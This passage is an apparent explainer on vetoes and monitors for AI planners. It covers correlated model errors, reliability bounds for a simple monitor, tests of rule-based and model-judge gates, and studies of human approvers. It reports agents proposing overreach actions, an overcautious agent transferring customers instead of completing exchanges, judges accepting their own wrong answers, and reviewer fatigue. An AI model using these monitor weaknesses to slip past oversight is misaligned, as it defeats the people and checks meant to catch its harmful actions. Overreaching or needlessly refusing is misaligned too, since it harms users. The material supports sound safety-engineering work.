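These percentages are not miss rates. A veto might work out its own answer and fire whenever that answer differs from the planner's. Such a veto misses an error only if it makes the same one. If it is wrong in half of the cases the planner gets wrong, and gives the planner's answer in 60% of those, it misses 30% of the planner's errors. If the two agreed only as often as expected by chance, 33%, it would miss 17%.

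Different models also tend to make the same errors outside general-knowledge tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation was 0.78 on questions that showed no sign of leaked answers, so leakage probably doesn't explain it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions, so a veto triggered by any disagreement could still have missed some errors, and it would have stopped many correct answers.

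*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a planner and veto. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged in a fresh session whether its own answer was correct. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Each model also judged the others' wrong answers without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. This is a strong reason not to use the same model as both planner and veto, although larger models might accept fewer wrong answers overall.

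Even when the models tackled the question again without seeing their first answer, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues had more success by reducing the disagreement between two answers to a single visible difference and asking a fresh session to look only for that. This caught 24% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but it also rejected 12% of the correct ones. A payments veto could similarly check whether the bank account matches the confirmed record, which is a narrower question than whether the payment looks right.

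Using a different model as the checker helps to some extent. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems and found that checking improved results most when the checker came from a different model family than the model it checked. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

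Experiments on generated code also show a partial benefit from combining programs by majority vote. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. In the missile-interception experiment, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs had the same geometrical mistake, even though different agents had written them in different programming languages. Voting in groups of three still cut average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. An operator can reasonably expect a different model to catch more errors, but has to measure how many more.

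### A complex system beside a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and engineers might plausibly make that claim about its design.

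Let *p*A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand. Let *p*B be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

Two ordinary failure rates can't be multiplied in this way because some demands are harder than others. If the complex system fails on a demand, that demand was probably hard, so another fallible system is more likely to fail on it too. But the presence of a fault in the simple system doesn't vary between demands, so the complex system's failure on a particular demand provides no information about whether the simple system has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby also make the worst-case assumption that a faulty simple system fails whenever the complex one does.

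In practice, assessors don't know either probability and have to estimate both. A failure of the complex system in testing might lead them to suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability *C* for faults common to both, and assume that such a fault makes the pair fail with certainty. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B,

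where *P*A and *P*B are the assessors' estimates in the absence of such a fault. With a *C* of 1 in 100,000, a *P*A of 1 in 1,000 and a *P*B of 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from *C*, so further work on either system alone can't bring the total below 1 in 100,000.

A planner with a veto resembles a variant in which one system does all the work and a simple monitor can only raise an alarm. For this arrangement the bound is a rate:

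missed vetoes per year ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*B,

where *F* is the number of harmful proposals a year and *M* covers failures through shared mechanisms, such as a database that both planner and veto read. With 730 harmful proposals a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the veto is imperfect, the bound is 0.73 a year plus *M*. This is an average over two very different possibilities. Most probably the veto is perfect and misses nothing, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a flaw and, on the worst-case assumption, misses all 730.

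To average one harmful action in ten years, the company would need the veto's chance of imperfection to be below 1 in 7,300, even if *M* were zero. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, so the target is possible but demanding. Improving the planner would help just as much as improving the veto. If the planner made only 73 harmful proposals a year, a 1 in 730 chance of imperfection would be enough.

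A veto can be claimed to be perfect only if it is simple enough to analyze thoroughly, preferably with a formal proof. If it fails even once in testing to block a plan it should have blocked, the claim no longer holds and the veto must be replaced entirely. A language model would not qualify, so an operator who uses one as a veto has two fallible systems, the planner and the veto, and must measure how often they fail together.

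A veto that works perfectly can still enforce the wrong rule. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from failing to verify the system against its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves. For a simple veto, the company should therefore put at least as much effort into questioning the rule as into checking the code.

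### The cost of needless vetoes

Littlewood and Rushby include needless activation in the same calculation. They multiply the rate of each kind of failure by its cost and add the results:

risk per year = cost of a missed veto × missed vetoes per year + cost of a false veto × false vetoes per year.

The 1% veto makes about 7,300 false vetoes a year and misses about 7 harmful actions. Including staff time and delays, the false vetoes cost the company more in total unless missing a harmful action costs at least 1,000 times as much as a false veto.

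A veto can fail by allowing an action it should block or by blocking one it should allow. It can be perfect in one of these respects and not the other, so Littlewood and Rushby estimate the probability of imperfection separately for each. A rule that blocks every payment to an unconfirmed account might never miss a payment to a fraudster's new account, but it will certainly block payments to some honest suppliers. If false vetoes are harmful, the veto needs either a very strong claim that it never issues them, such as a 1 in a million chance of imperfection, or test evidence that they are rare even if it is imperfect.

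Two aircraft incidents show the dangers of false vetoes and missed ones. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 had stalled and was rolling violently. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as bad data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, but the roll rates were real. On an Airbus A340 in 2005, a warning computer was programmed to ignore a low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. A fault stopped the fuel-control computer in charge from sending commands to the pumps, and two engines lost power although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An operator who adds a condition to reduce false vetoes should therefore repeat the tests for missed ones.

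### What a model update does to the evidence

Test results apply only to the version tested. If the veto is a language model and its supplier updates it, the count of failure-free tests returns to zero. The company can rerun its 22,000 stored cases, perhaps within hours, but the results are good evidence only if the developers didn't use those cases to improve the new version. Otherwise the veto may have learned the test cases without getting better at others. The company should keep some cases hidden from the developers, and replace them once they have been used to fix a failure.

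Updating the planner can also change the veto's miss rate, even if the veto stays the same. Suppose the new planner makes half as many harmful proposals, 365 a year instead of 730, but the ones it no longer makes were all easy to catch. The veto still misses about 7 a year, so the same amount of harm gets through, but the miss rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. The rate measured before the update no longer applies, whereas a proof that holds for any planner still would.

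Frequent updates also prevent live operation from providing strong evidence. If the company replaces its planner every six months, each version produces about 365 demands. Even with no misses, that is only enough to show that the miss rate is below about 0.8%, a limit about 60 times the target. An operator that rents its model over the internet also needs the supplier to keep the version fixed and give notice of changes. Otherwise, the operator won't know when its evidence no longer applies.

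Before switching to a new planner, the company can run it in shadow operation for a month. The planner would make about 60 harmful proposals in that time. If 5% of harmful proposals fall in a blind spot, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 does. To be sure of noticing it, staff would have to review all 60,000 proposals from that month.

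## Controlled tests of software vetoes on AI planners

Researchers can measure what a veto adds by running the same planner on the same tasks with the veto on and then off. Several teams did this in 2026, mostly with simulated homes and customer-service desks. How much the veto helped depended on how often the planner went wrong and whether it could recover after being blocked.

### When a veto adds value

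Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a gate that checks language models' plans for household chores in the AI2-THOR simulator. The gate is about 250 lines of ordinary code and calls no AI model. It tracks what the robot has found, what it is holding and which containers are open, and checks each planned action against that record. If a plan has the robot pick up a potato before opening the fridge, the gate blocks the step and reports which condition failed, and the language model rewrites that part of the plan. The check takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

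In tests with four models on 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions. It raised *step success*, the share of a plan's steps that the simulator accepts, by 0.107 (about 11 more accepted steps in every 100) for a planner that writes the whole plan in one go. The gain was 0.081 for a planner that first reasons in writing and 0.041 for one that splits the task into sub-goals. SAGE's own planner, which already checks its plans against the same rules, gained 0.016. Only the 0.107 gain was statistically significant.

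A veto can help only when the planner proposes something wrong, and the more structured planners did that less often. The gate may still have helped them, since an experiment with 38 tasks could easily have missed a real benefit, and 0.081 (p = 0.09) is not far below 0.107.

Step success probably overstates the gate's performance, because the gate's rules come from the same description of actions that the simulator's reference plans satisfy. Many of the blocked steps were impossible rather than dangerous, such as taking a potato out of a closed fridge, although a real robot arm might damage the door by trying. Bui and colleagues also tested the gate on VirtualHome, a separate household benchmark with its own scoring software. There, the gate raised the executability of two small models' plans by about 4 percentage points, lowered that of a larger model's plans by 1.5 points, and didn't change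 how often the plans were correct. The main results don't include the number of harmless actions that the gate blocked.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), which tested agents on hospital imaging tasks, shows more clearly the drawback of adding a veto to a good planner. Fixed rules blocked 196 actions, but only 71 of those blocks (36%) were justified. The justified share was 73% for Gemma-4-31B but 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which let no errors through even when access permissions were its only control.

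One rule caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks. It rejected claims about a task's status that had no defined check. Removing the rule would have raised the share of blocks that were justified from 36% to 53%, if none of the justified blocks came from it. An operator who upgrades a planner should therefore repeat the comparison and review the blocks rule by rule.

### Recovering after a block

A veto that only blocks plans can't increase the number of tasks completed. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks and moving packages. A program with an exact description of each problem checked their plans. Working alone, the largest model produced a valid plan for 82.8% of problems and the smallest for 10.4%. A veto that only blocked plans would have stopped all the invalid ones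 but left those percentages unchanged.

SafeInferCom intervenes while the model is still reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the software extracts the current plan and checks it. If the plan is valid, the software ends the reasoning and keeps the plan. If a step breaks a rule, it sends the model the faulty step and the reason. The success rate rose to 93.2% for the largest model and from 54.8% to 78.2% for the mid-sized one. Part of the gain came from keeping valid plans that the models would otherwise have lost. On one set of problems, the largest model had already found a valid plan in 84.4% of the cases it eventually got wrong.

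The smallest model improved only to 14.2%. It made the most mistakes for the checker to catch but could seldom use the feedback. A very weak planner with a good veto may therefore be safe but get almost nothing done.

Checking finished plans and returning the reasons for rejection, for up to three rounds, worked about as well, reaching 92.6% with the largest model and 83.2% with the middle one. With the largest model, combining both methods gave 98.4%. With SafeInferCom, that model's average time stayed at about 130 seconds, but the slowest 5% of problems took more than 357 seconds, up from 276.

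Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 500 problems, so an operator who can describe a task exactly enough to check any plan may not need a language model. Xu and colleagues respond that language models can interpret flexible instructions and that some settings have a checker but no ready-made conventional planner. VirtualHome is one such setting. SafeInferCom raised the middle model's success rate there from 20% to 59% but used more than three times as many tokens.

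### Tests on customer service

He and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison on business tasks. They used four language models as agents to test Soteria, which verifies a plan against written policy and then monitors each tool call. They compared it with no veto, NeMo Guardrails (a language model judges each call), AgentSpec (fixed rules) and Agent Behavioral Contracts (run-time checks of conditions that must hold). Every agent had the policy in its instructions, and succeeded only if it completed the task without breaking a rule. The table shows the results on 50 airline tasks for a small model and a large one.

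| Veto | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Claude Opus 4.6: violations | Claude Opus 4.6: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 34% | 11 | 52% |
| Model judge (NeMo) | 23 | 40% | 11 | 54% |
| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | 8 | 50% | 7 | 56% |
| Run-time contracts | 5 | 48% | 8 | 50% |
| Verified plan and monitor (Soteria) | 0 | 60% | 0 | 88% |

The judge made little difference. It was the same model as the agent, so it may have misread the policy in the same ways. Soteria's zero violations were expected because its monitor enforced the same rules used to count violations.

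Verifying the plan in advance prevented only a few violations. GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations when it followed an unverified plan. Verification reduced that to 10, and the count was 12 when the plan was divided into reusable parts. Adding the run-time monitor, which checks each action before the agent takes it, reduced the count to zero. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding figures were 27, 24, 22 and zero. The monitor was needed because agents often departed from their plans.

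The plan was more useful than the veto for completing tasks. On retail tasks without a veto, Opus called the required tool in only 57% of the cases that required changing an order, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one, it looked up the customer, order and product, then transferred the customer instead of making the exchange. With Soteria, it made the required changes, and its success rate rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. Much of that improvement came from telling a cautious agent what to do next, so an operator shouldn't credit it to the veto.

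Soteria's advantage over fixed rules was also smaller in a test where GPT-5.4-mini ran the airline tasks five times, with fewer attempts allowed at each plan. Soteria averaged 50.8% success and fixed rules 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Violations averaged 30.6 per run with no veto, 21.2 with the judge, 4.4 with fixed rules and zero with Soteria, so fixed rules removed about 86% of them. Fixed rules added almost nothing to the cost, whereas Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per airline task as no veto, depending on the model. Its planning typically added 0.4 to 2.7 seconds to each turn of the conversation.

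Enforcement sometimes reduced the number of tasks completed. On file-handling tasks, Opus finished 30.2% without a veto and 18.6% with Soteria. Without a veto, it finished only 11.6% without breaking a rule, so Soteria still came out ahead by the researchers' measure. But some rules required precautions such as reading a file back after writing it, and an operator who thought those precautions unimportant might prefer the 30.2% completion rate. The researchers did not count the harmless actions that each veto stopped.

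Most customer-service tasks never triggered the veto in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which used the same airline and retail benchmark. Researchers ran each task four times with each of several models. The veto blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 airline task-model pairs and 72 of 342 retail pairs. Enforcement preserved task success in those pairs and changed the average running time by less than 7%.

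Counting blocked calls can also overstate the harm prevented. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports 572 blocked calls in which a customer-service agent lacked authority, for instance because the customer hadn't confirmed a change or didn't own the account. It reports another 551 that didn't fit the agent's tools, nearly all from telecoms agents trying to operate the customer's own device. These 551 calls would probably have failed even without a veto.

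### Rules, formal checks and model judges

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and they catch any harm visible in the proposed action. *NOMOS* (2026) compared rules compiled from an airline's policy with a language-model judge in 250 simulated conversations. The rules took about 3 microseconds per decision. The judge required 347 model calls and lengthened the average conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. Task success did not differ significantly.

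*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec and several similar tools examine one call at a time, so they couldn't enforce a limit on a day's total payments. Fixed rules also miss harm that depends on context. In an example from *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), an agent that needs disk space proposes deleting a backup folder called "active". It takes the name to mean backups in progress, but the folder holds the database's only restore points. The agent has permission to delete files there, so an ordinary access rule allows the command.

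He and Yu built a system in which several language models vote on changes to cloud systems. They tested it on 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, with five trials of each. They wrote the changes from templates, so the experiment tested the vetoes without a live planner.

| Veto | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
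| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel with different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel using one model did no better than a single reviewer, as one would expect if its members make the same errors. When the researchers simulated fully correlated failures in the mixed panel, its share of unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 8.4%. Replacing specialist instructions, such as those for a security auditor or a backup reviewer, with generic ones raised unsafe approvals to 14.8% and false rejections to 15.1%. The full panel typically took 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes, which went to two reviewers, and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, which went to seven.

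These figures come from the system's developers, He and Yu, who also wrote and labelled the test cases and wrote the fixed rules that their panel beat. The rules used only the structured request, while the models also received the evidence behind it, so some of the panel's advantage comes from extra information rather than better judgement.

*AgentTrust* (2026) reports that, on 630 test scenarios, adding a judge to fixed rules cut the share of harmful actions missed from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised the share of harmless actions stopped from 2.1% to 4.8%. The researchers had expected the combination to be better in every respect. The rules decided in about 2 milliseconds, and the judge took about 1.6 seconds on each action it reviewed.

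If those rates held at the company whose planner proposes 2,000 actions a day, 2 of them harmful, the rules alone would miss about 47 harmful actions a year, and adding the judge would reduce that to about 2. The judge would also add 54 false vetoes a day, or roughly 19,700 a year, which is about 440 for each extra harmful action stopped. That trade-off might be worthwhile for large payments but not for changes to a supplier's phone number, so the company could send only the large payments to the judge.

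The radiology test found a similar trade-off. With a model checker added to the rules, justified blocks rose from 71 to 191 and unnecessary ones from 125 to 404. But a judge can be less strict than other designs. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a judge with a gate based on an editable tree of policies. On 64 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks, the gate refused 25 actions and the judge refused three. Nobody labelled the refused actions individually, so some refusals may have been justified. The agent completed 51 tasks with the gate and 57 with the judge, a difference that could be due to chance. The gate's reviews took 1.33 seconds per task and the judge's took 4.80.

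Formal checks can cover a whole sequence of actions, including steps that the agent must take later. Most of the work comes before the system runs, when someone translates the policy into logic. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each benchmark. Software can do some of the translation. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model drafted 16 rules from an airline policy, and they gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. Bui and colleagues used records of successful and failed actions to recover 14 of their household simulator's 16 rules. A person still has to find the remaining errors, since one bad rule can cause many false vetoes, as in the radiology test.

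Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check is enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. For example, before a care-home robot sets out to visit patients, software can reject a plan to enter rooms during rest hours. Whether a room is closed for a clinical procedure depends on current conditions, and the robot's speed can be checked only while it moves. The same reasoning applies to payments if a supplier's bank details can change between approval and transfer.

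### From benchmark to live operation

In these tests, the rules were mostly given in advance, and the researchers could treat them as correct. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover gaps in the formal description or errors in perceiving the world. The simulators also supplied the true state of the environment. Bui and colleagues' gate could rely on the simulator's list of visible objects, while a veto on payments might have only yesterday's account balance.

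The airline benchmark also leaves an unusually large share of the checking to the veto. Its policy document states twice that the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules. If a real airline's booking system already rejects some forbidden cancellations, an extra veto will prevent fewer of them than it did in the tests.

Harmful cases are far more common in benchmarks than they are likely to be in actual use. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), 24 of the 50 airline tasks should be refused. In He and Yu's test, about a third of the changes were unsafe, and 93.9% of the mixed panel's rejections were correct. At the company with 2 harmful proposals in 2,000, only about 3% of the same panel's rejections would be correct.

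Results on ordinary tasks also say little about resistance to deliberate evasion, and Bensalem and colleagues note that language models are vulnerable to manipulation.

The AI planners with the most power have been studied least on live systems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and IT systems, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information or diagnose faults. The evidence was much less complete for agents that change configurations, the agents that most need a veto.

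Finally, no real person in these experiments needed the actions that were blocked. In He and colleagues' airline tests, a language model played the customer, so a wrongly refused cancellation only lowered a score. A real passenger might lose the fare or miss a rebooking deadline. The tests timed the software in seconds, but in many businesses a blocked action would wait for a person's approval, which could take much longer and introduce new errors.

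## Experiments on people as the veto

Many operators plan to have a person approve what an AI planner proposes, at least for the most important actions. An experiment on these reviewers has to count the safe actions they veto as well as the unsafe ones they approve, because a reviewer who vetoes everything will never approve an unsafe action.

Researchers name three ways people misuse a system's advice. *Computer Says No* (2021) defines *automation bias* as accepting wrong advice without questioning it or looking for more information. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a system's advice even when it is good. *Selective adherence* means accepting advice when it fits what one already believes. If a planner has learned the same prejudice that its human reviewer holds, selective adherence produces a common-mode failure between a program and a person rather than between two programs.

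### Approving an agent's actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The errands required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

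Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions through, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88% approved a call to the airport that nobody had asked for. Excluding that call, this group blocked 68% of the overreach.

Another 44 participants had help from a language model, which allowed eight actions on its own and passed ten to the person. Those ten included all seven overreach actions, and participants approved 46% of them. If the model's objections had been final, they would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the tasks required. Seven scripted cases are too few to show that the model is reliable, but they show that people can still approve many of the overreach actions that a soft veto flags.

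The remaining 35 wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", rather than "allow" or "never". When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. This group blocked about 40% of overreach overall, roughly 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs.

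Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger trial in which programmers did far worse. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for approval by default before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had called this kind of decline approval fatigue.

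Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own code at risk, and the company doesn't report how many harmless commands they or the classifier stopped in the trial. Even so, the set-up is closer to a real planner than Yan's, because Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones, while more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach.

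In the trial, adding a person to the software veto would have stopped few additional dangerous commands. The classifier let 116 through, and testers had refused only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers had done as well on these commands as on the whole set, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so an operator can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the two separate rates.

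Developers' figures on ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click by reflex. A high approval rate is weak evidence of that, since most commands are safe. At the company whose planner makes 2 harmful proposals in 2,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. More worryingly, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which leaves some actions outside the veto.

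Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they suggest that people engage more with a plan than with a command late in a long series. An operator could therefore have a person judge the plan and leave individual steps to software, provided the software checks whether the agent keeps to the plan.

### Advice on hiring and lending

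Reviewers who judge other people also bring preferences about them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

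A third of the participants chose alone. The others saw grades from one of two AI models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants gave the generic model's grades as much weight as the fair model's. Those who chose without a model favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its own summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

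Yet participants disregarded much useful advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. They took on the bias despite ignoring so much of the advice, so frequent overrides do not prove that reviewers are catching the system's errors.

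The evidence on selective adherence is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. In their second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice, whether from an algorithm or a human, when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In the hiring and lending experiment, participants' own preferences affected their choices by the same amount with or without an AI model.

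### More work than reviewers can read

The researchers set the workload in these experiments, but in a business, a faster planner also produces more for people to check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague can approve or send back, so code review is an everyday human veto.

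The company reached 2.09 times its baseline after ten months. Total volume grew to 3.1 times the early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

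For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, but the number that no human had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Despite all this, the company merged the same share of changes as before, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. The merge rate is almost no evidence about the veto, because it would also stay steady if reviewers approved changes without reading them. The revert rate is better evidence, because developers would have had to undo more changes if reviewers had begun to approve many that broke things immediately. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the following week or two than to open a new feature.

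These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't reveal a security hole that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to change next year. He, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents. We also can't tell from the results whether the human comments had prevented few serious errors or the AI reviewers took over that job. A payments team would learn even less from a flat rate of recovered payments, and it may not be able to get back money sent to a fraudster, whereas developers can usually undo a bad code change.

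Open-source projects show a similar decline in review coverage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, although the gap vanished once the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made by a person with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster than core members.

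People seem to work harder on the AI-written changes they review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. However, effort doesn't guarantee that reviewers find defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what their agents had produced, but never generated the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially.

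### Rules that require a person

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of some systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies of this kind and argues that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can do the overseeing. If people can't, he argues, the policies do harm by giving the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because an official will sign off each decision, and when a decision turns out badly, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green would make institutional oversight, rather than oversight by individual officials, the central mechanism for regulating government algorithms.

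Anthropic's trial supports his premise for rapid approvals. Other research suggests that the premise depends on conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on a system's advice and social accountability reduced it, which matters for visible decision-makers such as judges. *Computer Says No* adds that reducing the mental load on reviewers also helps. (Merely telling them that they are responsible may not be enough.)

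People can also improve a system's work by steering it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which an agent working with a person performed better than an autonomous one. But supplying a preference or correcting the agent's course is a different task from spotting a rare harmful action, so those results don't show how well the same person would exercise a veto.

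Green's conclusion about policy holds up better against these replies than a blanket claim that people can't oversee machines. People deciding one action at a time stopped most of the overreach actions in Yan's experiment, all of which would have gone ahead with no veto. But a reviewer who stops 60% of harmful actions and one who stops 5% would both satisfy a rule that merely requires a person. An operator has to measure its own reviewers to find out which kind it has, because published research won't settle the question. Most of that research consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or of conceptual argument, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

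### When a human veto deserves credit

A reviewer needs time, so the proposed action must be able to wait safely. An article in The Parliament Magazine, which calls for the AI Act to mandate tests of human oversight, describes a fatal 2018 crash in which a self-driving car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Nobody could have exercised a veto in that time. Office work allows longer, but reviewing every action can take many hours. For the planner that proposes 2,000 actions a day, one person deciding at the eight-second pace of Yan's participants would need nearly four and a half hours. At two minutes each, the decisions would take 67 hours, the daily work of about nine full-time reviewers.

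Software must therefore decide most cases, so that people review only a few. If it passes on only the 40 actions a day with the most serious consequences, one person can spend two minutes on each and finish in 80 minutes. Adding routine cases would probably make the veto worse, because people learn to dismiss prompts that are nearly always harmless, as a Citigroup trader did with pop-up warnings in 2022.

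Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the planner. If a payment is fraudulent but the planner has written "Pay £9,000 to supplier's new account, details confirmed" on the screen, even a careful reviewer will still approve it. Ringing the supplier on a number already on file would expose the fraud. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had plenty of output to look at but lacked the decisive test, so the operator should work out in advance, for each type of action, what observation would show that the action is wrong.

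Reviewers need real authority to refuse as well as a working "refuse" button. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and didn't express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An operator can check its records for signs of real authority. If managers reverse most refusals, or if reviewers who refuse more fall behind on a target for cases closed, the reviewers have little of it.

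None of this shows how many harmful actions a reviewer catches. To measure that, the operator can plant test cases, as Anthropic did, by adding harmful proposals to the normal queue and ensuring that approving them has no effect. The queue should also contain harmless proposals that look odd, so that a reviewer can't score well by refusing anything unusual.

If a reviewer gets one planted case each working day and catches all 30 in six weeks, the rule of three lets the operator claim with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses no more than 10% of cases like these. Showing a miss rate of no more than 1% would take 300 catches in a row and more than a year, by which time the planner has probably changed. Each reviewer needs a separate count, and the planting has to continue, because a reviewer who expects a test every day may be more alert than one who meets a real fraud a few times a year.

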